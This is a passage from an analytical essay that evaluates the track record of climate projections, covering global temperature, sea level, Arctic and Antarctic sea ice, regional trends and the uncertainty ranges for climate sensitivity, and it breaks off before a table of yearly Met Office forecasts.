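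The rise from ten passes to 14 also makes the correction for forcing look better than it was. If wrong emissions had been the only serious problem, the correction should have raised most of the skill scores, but it raised eight, lowered eight and left one the same. It also added uncertainty about the real forcing, which tends to widen the error bars and make it easier for a projection to pass.

Many of the models whose scores fell date from the 1970s. In these models, the surface responds to forcing at once, with no delay from the ocean, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. But they also left out every driver of warming except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. In four of them, including Mitchell's, the two errors roughly cancelled, and the projected temperatures were consistent with observations.

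Errors that have cancelled each other out may not continue to do so. The climate scientist Wallace Broecker's 1975 projection, one of these four, scored 0.85 on the years up to 2010. Hausfather extended the comparison to 2016, by which time the projection was considerably too warm. Broecker's carbon dioxide figure for 2000 was close, at 373 parts per million against an actual 370, but his figure for 2016 was 20 parts per million too high.

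The 17 projections also provide much less evidence than 17 independent trials would. Eleven of them ran to 2017, so they all predicted the same recent warming, and one unusual decade would have affected all eleven scores. Hansen and his colleagues produced five of the 17. Any error in the estimates of real forcing would affect the assessment of every projection. The study may be better understood as showing that many modellers correctly anticipated one large event.

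Warming was not an obvious prediction in the 1970s, because scientists then thought that the world had been cooling for several decades. A forecast of no change was therefore a stronger benchmark than it now seems. John Sawyer of the UK's Met Office nevertheless estimated in 1972 that the world would warm by 0.6°C by 2000, and it warmed by between 0.51 and 0.56°C. Broecker wrote in 1975 that the cooling would give way to pronounced warming within a decade or so. Extrapolating the recent trend would have predicted further cooling. By the 1990s the warming was plain and easy to extrapolate, so a projection from that period should have to be more accurate than an extrapolation of the trend.

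### The forecasting researchers' objections

Forecasting researchers have argued that projections should be compared with rival forecasts, and some have argued that climate models hadn't even beaten a forecast of "no change". In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) used each year's temperature since 1850 as the forecast for every later year up to a century ahead. The average error of these forecasts was only 0.18°C after 20 years and 0.24°C after 50. They concluded that even a perfect forecast would hardly have helped policymakers.

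They then tested the IPCC's early projection of 0.03°C of warming a year. Between 1992 and 2008, its errors were 2% smaller than those of "no change" when both started from the 1991 temperature, and 16% smaller when both restarted from each successive year. The projection did worse against satellite data, with errors that ranged from 5% smaller to 82% larger than those of "no change". They acknowledged that seventeen years is a short test, so they applied the same rate to the years from 1851 to 1975 and found errors more than seven times as large as those of "no change".

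That last comparison is unfair because it applies the IPCC's projected rate to the nineteenth century, when forcing was growing far more slowly. The IPCC projected warming of 0.03°C a year for a world with the emissions of the 1990s and after.

Green and colleagues also made their own forecast, writing that their benchmark implied a temperature within 0.5°C of the 2008 figure in every remaining year of the century. That forecast failed within 16 years. According to Forster and colleagues, 2024 was 1.51°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, while 2006–2015 was about 0.94°C warmer. The difference is about 0.57°C, and 2008 was one of the cooler years of its decade. The no-change benchmark had small errors for most of the period after 1850 because there had been little forcing to change the temperature.

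Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, made a more careful case. They did not find the argument for "no change" strong at horizons of 10 to 20 years, and they compared climate models with better alternatives. These included Holt's method, which updates its estimates of a series' level and trend as new data arrive and then extends the trend, and a neural network that learned a statistical relation between temperature and carbon dioxide emissions.

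Few climate modellers had kept forecasts that could be scored this way. Fildes and Kourentzes used the only set they could find, from DePreSys, a system at the Met Office's Hadley Centre. DePreSys starts a climate model from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean and runs it ten years ahead. The table shows the average errors in degrees Celsius.

| Method | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 |
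|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.202 | 0.152 | 0.202 |
| Holt's trend | 0.088 | 0.184 | 0.355 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.088 | 0.154 | 0.195 |
| DePreSys | 0.127 | – | – |

In the only period for which Fildes and Kourentzes could compare all four methods, the climate model was much more accurate than a forecast of "no change". Except at one to four years ahead, however, it was less accurate than a method simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. Combining the model with Holt's trend reduced the errors by 18%, which suggested to them that the model was not capturing the warming trend properly. They thought it implausible that models which did poorly over ten years would do well over longer periods, and argued that governments should not rely on them so heavily.

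In *Commentary on "Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change"*, the climate scientist Noel Keenlyside (2011) welcomed the exercise but doubted the results, arguing that there were very few independent cases and that the rankings shifted with the period and the horizon. The table supports him. There were only 16 ten-year forecasts from DePreSys, and they overlapped heavily. Holt's method was the joint best in 1992–2007, when the temperature was rising steadily, but it was worse than "no change" over the longer periods, which included changes of direction. Extrapolation works well until the trend changes, but it can't predict when that will happen.

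Keenlyside also said that a ten-year forecast does not necessarily test a hundred-year projection, since much depends on the initial state of the ocean over ten years and on greenhouse gases over a hundred. Hawkins and Sutton found that uncertainty is smallest, relative to the expected warming, about forty years ahead. This supports Keenlyside, because it means a model can do worse at ten years than at forty.

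Fildes and Kourentzes also compared climate simulations with local temperatures in six places, including Athens and Khartoum, and found that ten years ahead the simulations' errors were 2.7 times those of a "no change" forecast. The same reply largely answers this finding. These simulations did not start from observed conditions and, as Keenlyside noted, include only outside influences on the climate, so nobody should have expected them to follow local temperatures over a decade. The comparison was still useful because government agencies and companies were already using local projections to study the effects of climate change.

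Fildes and Kourentzes also published forecasts for the next twenty years. Holt's method forecast 0.30°C of warming from 2007 to 2017, and the neural network with emissions forecast 0.16°C. A second neural network, which used only past temperatures and no physics, had been more accurate than DePreSys in 1992–2007, with an average error of 0.098°C over 16 forecasts. It forecast that the world would cool by about 0.35°C between 2007 and 2027, but the world has warmed instead, and the average temperature for 2016–2025 was 0.32°C above that for the decade before.

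On the main question, the two researchers were closer to the climate scientists than their title might suggest. The network that included emissions gave the most accurate twenty-year forecasts for 1978–2007, with an average error of 0.131°C against 0.273°C for "no change". They took this as unequivocal support for emissions as a cause of warming. They also accepted that accuracy on past data can't be the only criterion for a model meant to describe conditions nobody has yet observed.

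A later criticism, *Testing the historic tracking of climate models* (2016), examined how well 22 models simulated past temperatures. The simulated temperatures correlated highly with the real ones but drifted away from them over the long run. Any two series that rise over time will correlate, so the high correlations are weak evidence in the models' favour. The drift is harder to interpret because it could come from errors in the assumed forcing or errors in the models' physics.

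### Is warming now outrunning the models?

The scores by Hausfather and colleagues stop in 2017, and warming has been faster since then. The world warmed by about 0.85°C between 1970 and 2016, or 0.18°C per decade. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming is now 0.27°C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4°C. The average temperature for 2016–2025 was 1.26°C above that of 1850–1900, and they attribute 1.24°C of this to human activity.

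The IPCC's early projection of 0.3°C per decade was too high for the years after 1990, but it is close to the present rate. The recent faster warming also makes later projections that had seemed slightly too warm look more accurate. Hausfather estimated that the models in the IPCC's 2013 report warmed 16% faster than observed between 1970 and 2016, or 9% faster when he compared equivalent temperature measures. The 1995 and 2001 projections, which were already too low, have probably fallen further below observations.

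In its 2021 report, the IPCC projected warming of 0.16 to 0.36°C per decade between 2001–2020 and 2021–2040 under an intermediate emissions scenario. The observed trend for 2016–2025 was 0.30°C per decade, in the upper part of that range. The estimate for human-caused warming is almost exactly in the middle of the range.

Ten-year trends in observed temperature are a poor guide to whether warming is speeding up, because one El Niño near either end can change them greatly. The observed trend for 2010–2019 was 0.37°C per decade, so on that measure warming has since slowed. The exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024 is a poor guide for the same reason. By contrast, Forster and colleagues found that 2025 was a normal year for the current level of human-caused warming.

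The rate of human-caused warming is steadier and has risen since the 2000s. Forster and colleagues attribute most of the acceleration to cuts in aerosol pollution. The rate has fallen slightly over the last three years because aerosol emissions are falling more slowly.

Few people dispute that aerosol cuts have added to recent warming. James Hansen and colleagues have argued that the effect is much larger than the IPCC's assessment allows, that the climate is more sensitive than its best estimate, and that warming will therefore be faster than mainstream projections. Critics, including the climate scientist Michael Mann, reply that temperatures remain within the range models projected.

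The two parts of Hansen's argument are linked. The IPCC's figures for 2019, 1.29°C of human-caused warming and 2.72 watts per square metre of forcing, imply a TCR of about 1.9°C. If aerosols were cooling the planet by half a watt per square metre more than the IPCC estimates, the net forcing would be only 2.22 watts per square metre, and the same warming would imply a TCR of about 2.3°C. It is therefore hard to tell from past temperatures whether the climate is sensitive and weakly forced or less sensitive and strongly forced. Hausfather's second test has the same weakness, because it relies on an estimate of the real forcing.

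So far, the temperature record favours the critics on the narrow question of whether warming has left the projected range, but it is weaker evidence about who is right on climate sensitivity. Faster warming caused by cleaner air will end once the air is clean, whereas a more sensitive climate would warm faster for as long as greenhouse gases accumulate. If Forster and colleagues are right that the slower decline in aerosol emissions is already slowing warming, the next decade should be a better test than the last. At the present rate, human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C in about 2030.

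## Which other climate projections have missed, and in which direction?

A government planning a sea wall needs to know how far the sea will rise, and a farm ministry needs to know where rain will fall. Climate scientists have a more mixed record on such questions than on global average temperature. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, reviewed published comparisons of models with observations for 27 trends. They judged that models had got ten right in both direction and size, and seven in direction only. Models and observations disagreed on six, and four were too uncertain to call.

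In most of these comparisons, researchers ran fairly recent models over past decades, using the best estimates of the greenhouse gases, aerosols and eruptions that actually occurred, and compared the results with measurements. The test of Hansen's 1988 paper, by contrast, checked an old projection. A match in these comparisons is weaker evidence than a projection that came true, because the modellers already knew what had happened. Mismatches are more serious than missed projections, because a wrong guess about future emissions cannot explain them, though errors in the estimates of past forcing can. For example, one generation of models failed to reproduce a weakening of summer storms in the Northern Hemisphere and the next succeeded, possibly because it used different aerosol figures.

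### What early models got right

The models of the 1970s and 1980s were crude, but they correctly projected that the land would warm more than the ocean and the Arctic more than the rest of the world. They also correctly projected that the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, would cool while the surface warmed, because extra carbon dioxide at that height gives off more heat to space. This cooling helps identify the cause of global warming, since a brighter sun would have warmed the stratosphere too.

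Models also showed the air high above the tropics warming faster than the surface, but early satellite and balloon measurements found little warming there. The expected pattern began to appear as researchers improved the measurements. Most model runs still show too much warming there, though, and the gap grew again when researchers revised the dataset that had shown the most warming. Simpson and colleagues think the gap probably has several causes, including natural fluctuations, remaining measurement errors and some models' excessive sensitivity.

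A few of the successes concern winds, which are harder to simulate than temperature. Models correctly predicted that the Southern Hemisphere's westerly winds would move towards the pole as the ozone layer thinned, and that the shift would stall once ozone began to recover. The stall is the more impressive success, because simply extrapolating the trend would not have predicted it.

### Sea level

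The IPCC's 1996 report projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over thirty years. Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared this with satellite measurements, which began in the early 1990s and show a rise of 9 cm. In Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Törnqvist says they were "quite amazed" at how good the early projections were.

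However, the report underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Scientists then knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw. Since the projected total was only about 1 cm too low, the report must have overestimated the other contributions, such as the expansion of warming seawater, by roughly 1 cm in total. The overall projection was close partly because these errors offset each other, as happened with the carbon-dioxide-only models of the 1970s. This is a concern for longer projections, because the ice sheets could eventually raise the sea by metres.

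The size of the error also depends on which measurements the projection is compared with. Hamlington, Vinogradova and colleagues (2024) estimated that sea level rose 11.1 cm between 1993 and the end of 2023. By that estimate, a projection of 8 cm would be more than a quarter too low, rather than about a tenth.

The IPCC's next report, in 2001, seemed to do much worse. It projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but satellites recorded 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, according to Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*. Using later data, Hamlington and colleagues estimate that the rate was about 2.1 mm a year in 1993 and 4.5 mm in 2023. If the rate increased steadily, it averaged about 2.6 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, and the shortfall was about half as large as it first appeared. The central projection in the IPCC's 1990 report was higher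 than the rise that followed.

Projections of local sea level have a shorter track record, because the IPCC's model-based projections covered only the global average until its fifth assessment in 2013 (Slangen and colleagues, 2022). Camargo and colleagues, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, checked that assessment's regional projections against satellite data for 2007–2022. After they filtered out most of the internal variability, the observations were within the projections' 90% range across 96% of the ocean's area. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others, but they tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from added water, including water from melting ice. That is the opposite of the 1996 error, although fifteen years is a short test.

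### Arctic sea ice

Researchers have judged models of Arctic sea ice differently depending on when they tested them. All the models in the IPCC's 2007 report showed September ice declining between 1953 and 2006, but *Arctic sea ice decline* (2007) reported that few or none of their runs showed it declining as fast as it did. The next generation of models came closer, but Stroeve and colleagues (2012) found that most of the runs still lost ice too slowly between 1979 and 2011. In 16% of the runs, the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so even three decades might not be enough to reveal the effect of greenhouse gases.

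Arctic sea ice loss then slowed. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant decline in September ice between 2005 and 2024. The measured loss was about 0.3 million square kilometres a decade, a quarter to a fifth of the rate between 1993 and 2012. Averaged across climate models, the chance of a slowdown at least this large was nearly 20%. It ranged from 0% to about 40% in individual models, and the two that never produced such a slowdown are both highly sensitive to greenhouse gases.

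The models looked too cautious about ice loss in 2012, but when compared with observations from 2005–2024 alone, most runs lost ice too fast. Chance probably explains part of both results. England and colleagues cite several studies which conclude that internal variability contributed at least as much as human influence to the rapid loss in the 2000s. But the models may also be flawed. Among the generation that Stroeve tested, only the runs with too much global warming reproduced the observed ice loss. This suggests that the models lost too little ice for each degree of warming, and that the runs with the right amount of ice loss got there only because their excess warming made up the difference.

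The slowdown also appeared in winter, but it has ended there. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, report that late-winter ice shrank by 5.8% between 2024 and 2025, the largest one-year fall in the satellite record. The fall was outside the range that covers 95% of comparable model results, but within the full range. With 2026 included, the twenty-year winter trend is again statistically significant. The summer slowdown has not clearly ended. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, reports that the 2026 summer minimum tied for the tenth lowest on record. England and colleagues had estimated a nearly even chance that the summer slowdown would last another five years.

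### Antarctic sea ice

The models have done worse in the Antarctic, where sea ice grew by about 2% a decade from 1979 to 2014 while the world warmed. It then shrank six to eight times as fast as it had grown, and in ten years lost more than it had gained in the previous 35. Roach and Polvani (2026), in *Persistent Antarctic Sea Ice Biases in CMIP6 Models*, compared runs of the latest generation of models with the observed growth and decline. Only 8 of 462 runs matched the growth, only 12 of 218 matched the decline, and none resembled the observations in both periods.

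Even the runs that matched the growth had far too little ice to begin with, in many cases less than half the real area. The eight runs with the most realistic amount of ice showed it declining strongly in years when it actually grew.

A more optimistic 2024 study by Holmes and colleagues fitted a single straight line to the years 1979–2023 and concluded that the recent losses had brought observations "back into line with the models". Roach and Polvani object that the ice has not followed anything like a straight line. They have the better argument, because the line explains only about a tenth of the variation. A model in which the ice declines steadily could pass the test without reproducing the growth or the sudden reversal.

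Their own test was strict, because a run had to fall within one standard error of the observed trend, and many modelling centres had supplied only a few runs. To allow for this, they widened each model's range to two standard deviations of internal variability. This made only two more models consistent with the growth.

Nobody has settled what the models are missing. One candidate is meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet, which may have helped the sea ice grow and which these models don't simulate. Others include errors in clouds and winds, and ocean grids too coarse to represent small eddies. Researchers can reproduce the observed changes when they make a model's winds follow the real ones, so the error may be in the simulated atmosphere or in how it interacts with the ocean and ice.

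### The tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean

Simpson and colleagues consider the tropical Pacific the most prominent disagreement between models and observations. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the eastern side more than the western side, which reduces the temperature difference between them. Since 1979 the observed difference has grown, and part of the eastern Pacific has cooled. Only one of 495 model runs had a trend as large as the central estimate of the observed trend, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate.

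This error could affect projections for much of the world, because the tropical Pacific influences winds and rainfall far away. It also suggests that the models' accuracy on global temperature may come partly from errors that cancel out. A warm eastern Pacific raises the global average, as it does during El Niño, so warming it too much probably pushes the models' global average too high. Yet the world has warmed more than the models would suggest given how little the eastern Pacific has warmed, so the models may have warmed other places too little.

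The Southern Ocean has also cooled slightly since 1979, whereas models generally show it warming. This error may be connected to the one in the Pacific. When researchers artificially cool the Southern Ocean in a model, the South Pacific cools too. But winds can also carry the influence of the tropics southwards, and some researchers think the Pacific error begins in the tropics, where the models' average conditions are already wrong.

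Internal variability might still explain some of the Pacific trend, but only if it was very unusual or is much larger than most models simulate. The record El Niño of 2026 has warmed the eastern Pacific and may weaken the observed trend for a while, but it won't resolve how much of the trend is due to internal variability.

### Rainfall, winds and regional heat

Rainfall projections are most accurate when researchers combine data from the whole globe. Both models and observations show the heaviest downpours becoming more intense. Both also show a growing contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics, but the observed increase is larger than in most model runs. Rainfall has also become more variable, though perhaps by less than the models indicate.

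For individual regions, it is often hard to say what the projection was. Oreskes and colleagues (2010) noted that models which agreed about global temperature diverged widely about regional rainfall. If some models show a region becoming wetter and others drier, almost any outcome will be consistent with one of them, and the projection is too imprecise to be clearly wrong or to be useful.

Models have clearly missed some regional changes. Winter winds over the North Atlantic have strengthened since 1951, affecting European rainfall, but models do not reproduce the strengthening. Extreme summer heat has increased faster in western and central Europe than models typically show. In the American Midwest, the hottest days have warmed less than in most models, partly because of internal variability and possibly because more intensive farming has changed the land. Over dry land, the air near the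 ground has not become moister on average, whereas models show it becoming moister at about the rate physics would suggest if there were enough water to evaporate.

The table sorts the 27 verdicts by Simpson and colleagues according to subject.

| Subject | Right direction and size | Right direction only | Disagreement | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, heat, humidity and sea ice | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
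| Rainfall | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Winds, storms and circulation | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Models clearly do better on large scales. All six disagreements concern particular regions, while global temperature, total atmospheric moisture and worldwide extremes of rainfall are among the successes. The results for temperature and circulation differ less than one might expect, and mainly in how many trends are uncertain. Researchers have few direct measurements of some winds, so they rely on reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a model, and these can give quite different trends. The row for rainfall contains only three broad trends, so it is little guide to whether a projection for one valley would succeed.

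The number of misses may also be misleading. Simpson and colleagues point out that a disagreement is probably easier to publish than a success, and that researchers who test enough regions and periods will find some disagreements by chance. Some disagreements have disappeared on closer inspection. Earlier studies found that winter cold extremes in the Northern Hemisphere were becoming more common, contrary to the models, but those studies had not allowed for changes in where measurements were available. When this is corrected, both models and observations show the extremes becoming less common.

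### Do scientists err on the side of least drama?

Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists, though often accused of alarmism, tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and therefore demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. As evidence, they cite the low sea-level projection of 2001 and the unexpectedly fast loss of Arctic ice. They also note that the IPCC's projections had left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

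Brysse and colleagues think fear of criticism adds to the effect. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared, so newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

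Their best example is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea level rise. Scientists had recently seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than in their models. The IPCC could have used those models with warnings, given several rough estimates, or presented its figures as a probable lower bound. Instead it assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the scientists who wrote the IPCC's projection said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. Nobody will be able to check the range against the outcome until much later in the century.

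Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls such examples "weak tea". He thinks they show that scientists prefer quantities they can calculate, not that they dislike drama. He adds that some scientists have made dramatic forecasts with little physical basis, including some that the Arctic would soon lose its summer ice. In a comment under the post, a fellow scientist who signed as Stefan replied that such people are exceptions. He suggested that scientists who have lived in a stable world find it hard to imagine a very different one, that those who make bold claims risk ridicule, and that a consensus report will favour claims most of its authors can accept.

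Across the wider record, models have erred in both directions rather than consistently towards caution. Of the 13 trends that Simpson and colleagues rate as disagreements or only partly right, models showed too little change in six, including European summer heat and the contrast between wet and dry regions in the tropics. They showed too much in five, including the warming of the Southern Ocean and of the air above the tropics. The remaining two are Arctic sea ice, where the direction of the error depends on the period, and the tropical Pacific, where the observed change was the opposite of the one projected. Overestimating a change can also make projections too optimistic. Models overstated how much moisture the air over dry land would gain, so the real outcome is worse for farmers there.

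Most of these misses are weak evidence about scientists' temperament, because they come from the models' physics rather than from a decision about what to publish. That includes the Arctic ice miss, which Brysse and colleagues counted as support for their thesis. The thesis is more plausible where people had to exercise judgement, as in 2007. Some direct testimony also supports it. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been worse than the figures it published.

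Schmidt's explanation seems to fit more of the evidence, because scientists who leave out what they can't calculate may err in either direction. The sea-level projections were too low because they omitted changes in ice-sheet flow, while leaving out the ice sheets' meltwater may have made Antarctic sea ice melt too quickly in the models. A planner who responded to the least-drama argument in 2013 by expecting faster change everywhere would probably have improved on the older sea-level projections, but would have made the forecast for September Arctic sea ice worse.

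## Have the stated uncertainty ranges been wide enough?

A projection can still be useful to a planner when its central estimate is wrong, as long as its range includes the outcome. For long-term warming, the most important range is the one for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Nobody can check that range against the outcome, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the climate would take centuries to adjust if it did. We can only examine how scientists arrived at the range, and whether ranges they made in similar ways have included the actual outcomes.

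### The range for climate sensitivity

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney advised the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. *Three Degrees of Consensus*, by the science journalist Richard Kerr (2004), reports that Syukuro Manabe's climate model gave about 2°C and James Hansen's about 4°C, so Charney subtracted half a degree from the lower figure and added half a degree to the higher one to get the range.

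This rough range of 1.5 to 4.5°C lasted for decades. The IPCC repeated it in its first three reports, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013, partly because the world had warmed slowly in the preceding years. That slow period now looks like a poor guide to climate sensitivity. Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) note in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* that the unusual pattern of warming in the Pacific may have biased some studies that favoured a low sensitivity.

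The range narrowed after Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined three kinds of evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They added up separate estimates of the feedbacks from clouds, water vapour and ice, worked out which sensitivities fitted the warming since the nineteenth century, and used evidence from ancient climates. At the height of the last ice age, for example, the world was about 5°C colder than before industrialisation, and forcing was roughly 8 watts per square metre lower. If the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide by the same amount per watt, the 3.93 watts from a doubling would produce 5 × 3.93 / 8, or about 2.5°C, of warming.

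Each method alone leaves a wide range, but the methods have different weaknesses. The main uncertainty comes from clouds in the feedback estimates, aerosols in the historical record, and past temperatures in the ice age evidence. For the sensitivity to be 1.5°C, all three would have to be wrong in the same direction. Sherwood and colleagues found a two-in-three chance that the sensitivity was between 2.6 and 3.9°C, or between 2.3 and 4.5°C if they allowed for different assumptions. The IPCC's 2021 report gave 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range (at least a 66% chance of containing the true value) and 2 to 5°C as the very likely range (at least 90%).

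How much to trust the narrower range depends on whether the errors are independent. If three estimates each have a typical error of 1°C and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 1/√3, or about 0.58°C. But if all three contain the same mistake, averaging does not remove it, and the combined range is too narrow. The three methods share some physics, including the estimate of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

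### The case against low values

Since 2025, researchers have used Earth's energy imbalance, the heat the planet gains minus the heat it loses, to argue that low climate sensitivities are less likely than the IPCC thought. In the heat-balance equation N = F − αΔT, a less sensitive climate has a larger α, so it sheds more heat for each degree of warming and should have a smaller imbalance (N) today.

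Hausfather puts the imbalance at about 1.25 watts per square metre over the past decade. Combining this with the IPCC's figures for 2019 (2.72 watts of forcing and 1.29°C of warming) gives α = (2.72 − 1.25) / 1.29, or 1.14. Dividing the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide by α gives a sensitivity of about 3.4°C. If aerosols are cooling the planet by half a watt more than the IPCC estimated, the estimate rises to 5.2°C, and if they are cooling it by half a watt less, it falls to 2.6°C. The imbalance therefore helps to estimate sensitivity, but the old uncertainty about aerosols limits the precision of the result.

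*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared 30 climate models with satellite observations. Over 2001–2025, the average imbalance was consistent with the observations in 13 models, too low in 15 and too high in two. Models with climate sensitivities of 3 to 5°C fitted best.

Myhre and colleagues split the trend in Earth's energy imbalance since 2001 into absorbed sunlight and emitted heat, because models with quite different sensitivities produced similar total trends. As the world warms, it loses snow and ice and its clouds change, so it absorbs more sunlight, but the warmer surface also sends more heat to space. Both trends are strong in sensitive models, where they largely cancel, and weak in insensitive ones. Satellite measurements show two strong trends, and every model with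 a sensitivity of 2.93°C or less fell outside the observed range.

Taken literally, that result would remove more than a quarter of the IPCC's likely range. Myhre and colleagues conclude more modestly that a sensitivity as low as 2.5°C is unlikely. Low-sensitivity models can be reconciled with the observed sunlight trend only if they understate the effect of falling aerosol pollution by at least 50%. The researchers also checked whether the odd pattern of Pacific warming could explain the mismatch, but low-sensitivity models still fell well short when they used observed sea temperatures.

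But satellites show a larger rise in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than any of the models, including the sensitive ones. In Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show*, the climate scientist Seiji Yukimoto suggests that models may misrepresent how clouds respond to changes in aerosols. If that explains most of the gap, the extra sunlight is partly a sign of stronger forcing and is weaker evidence about sensitivity.

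Bimpiri and colleagues are also cautious about the trend. Most models overestimated the imbalance early in the satellite record and underestimated it later. This pattern looks more like the result of natural variability or wrong forcing than of too low a sensitivity, which should have made the imbalance too small throughout. The new evidence seems strong enough to make a sensitivity of 2 to 2.5°C less plausible, but not to settle whether the true value is 3 or 4°C.

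### Why the spread of models is not a probability

Climate projections often come with a range that covers most of the results from a set of models. Even if 90% of models warm by between 2 and 4°C, the chance of such warming is not necessarily 90%. It would be if the models were a random sample from a population centred on the truth, but each modelling centre contributes the best model it can build, and none sets out to explore the extremes. Hansen (2026) warned in a newsletter, *2026 On Track for Warmest Year*, that the "fog" of model results "should not be misinterpreted as a probability distribution for the real world".

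Many of the models also share code. Of the 30 that Bimpiri and colleagues used, Britain's UKESM1, Australia's ACCESS-CM2 and South Korea's KACE all contain versions of the Met Office's atmosphere model. If that code handles a type of cloud badly, the mistake counts three times, and the agreement between the three may look like confirmation. Pooling all the runs would make the problem worse, because four models supplied 165 of the 239 runs and the resulting range would mostly describe those four.

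The number of runs can determine whether an observation appears to fall outside the models' range. Myhre and colleagues used one run per model and found that the imbalance in 2023, 1.8 watts per square metre, was higher than in any of them. Bimpiri and colleagues used all 239 runs, and the same observation fell within the range. Both studies used models of the same generation, so the range was wider because an extreme year was more likely to occur by chance in a larger number of runs, not because the models were more realistic.

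The spread of model results can be too wide as well as too narrow. *Trends, Skill, and Sources of Skill in Initialized Climate Forecasts* examined seasonal forecasts of global temperature for 1991–2024 from a group of North American models. In short-range forecasts, each model's runs were too close together, so the actual temperature fell outside them too often. The spread of the pooled models was too wide. A set of models can therefore include the actual outcome because the models differ from each other, even if each model's own range is too narrow.

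The IPCC had long recognised the problem. In its 2013 report, it took the range that contained 90% of models' projections of global temperature and gave it only a two-in-three chance of containing the actual temperature. The problem became more urgent with the next generation of models, in the sixth Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), for which modelling centres around the world ran the same experiments. The models' sensitivities ranged from 1.9 to 5.6°C, and the "hot models" at the top were more sensitive than other evidence suggested was likely.

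One hot model is Canada's CanESM5. Bimpiri and colleagues found that all 25 of its runs had both more warming and a larger energy imbalance than the real world in recent decades. A simple average of models would give it the same weight as a model that matched the record.

The IPCC stopped doing this for its 2021 projections of global temperature. It adjusted the models' projections according to how well the models had reproduced past warming, and combined the results with those of a simple model that used the sensitivity range from its other evidence. Hot models therefore had less influence. This was reasonable, but it made the temperature range depend more on expert judgement and on the sensitivity range being right.

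Climate models that warm too much are still useful for some purposes. In CanESM5, runs with a larger initial imbalance warmed more over the next twelve years. This relationship was close to the one in other models, and it passed through the observed values even though every run was too warm. Someone studying rainfall in a world 3°C warmer can use a model that reaches that temperature too early, as long as they ignore when it does.

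### A model that has to fit the record

Another way to get a better range is to run a simple climate model with many different settings and discard the versions that don't fit the evidence. Researchers do this with FaIR, which calculates concentrations, forcing and global temperature from emissions without simulating weather. It runs fast enough for them to try more than a million combinations of settings, such as how strongly aerosols cool the planet and how quickly the ocean takes up heat.

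Researchers reject combinations of parameter values that reproduce past temperatures badly. From the rest, they select a group whose overall spread matches the evidence on several quantities at once. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026) used a group of 841 combinations, constrained to match historical warming, ocean heat uptake and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. If climate policies stay at 2025 levels, this group gives 2.9°C of warming by 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.2 to 3.9°C.

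That range is easier to interpret as a probability than the spread of a few dozen large models, because every member met the same tests. But the probability still depends on the assumed emissions path and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. If the recent studies of the energy imbalance are right, some of the cooler members should probably be removed, which would shift the range upwards. FaIR also cannot simulate a collapse of ocean circulation. Its agreement with past warming doesn't count as a test, because the researchers chose the members for that agreement.

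### Yearly forecasts and the miss of 2023

The coverage of uncertainty ranges can be measured for forecasts of next year's global temperature, which the Met Office has issued since 2000. Folland, Colman and colleagues (2013), in *High predictive skill of global surface temperature a year ahead*, found that the forecasts for 2000–2011 had a typical error of 0.07°C, compared with 0.10°C for assuming that next year would be the same as this one. The forecasts were about 0.05°C too warm on average, largely because the temperature record was missing data from the fast-warming Arctic, which made it slightly too cold.

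All twelve forecasts fell within the 95% limits of the observations. This is encouraging but doesn't measure how often outcomes fall within forecasters' stated ranges, because those limits describe errors in measuring the temperature, not the forecasters' uncertainty. The table compares more recent Met Office ranges with the outcomes, in degrees above the 1850–1900 average.

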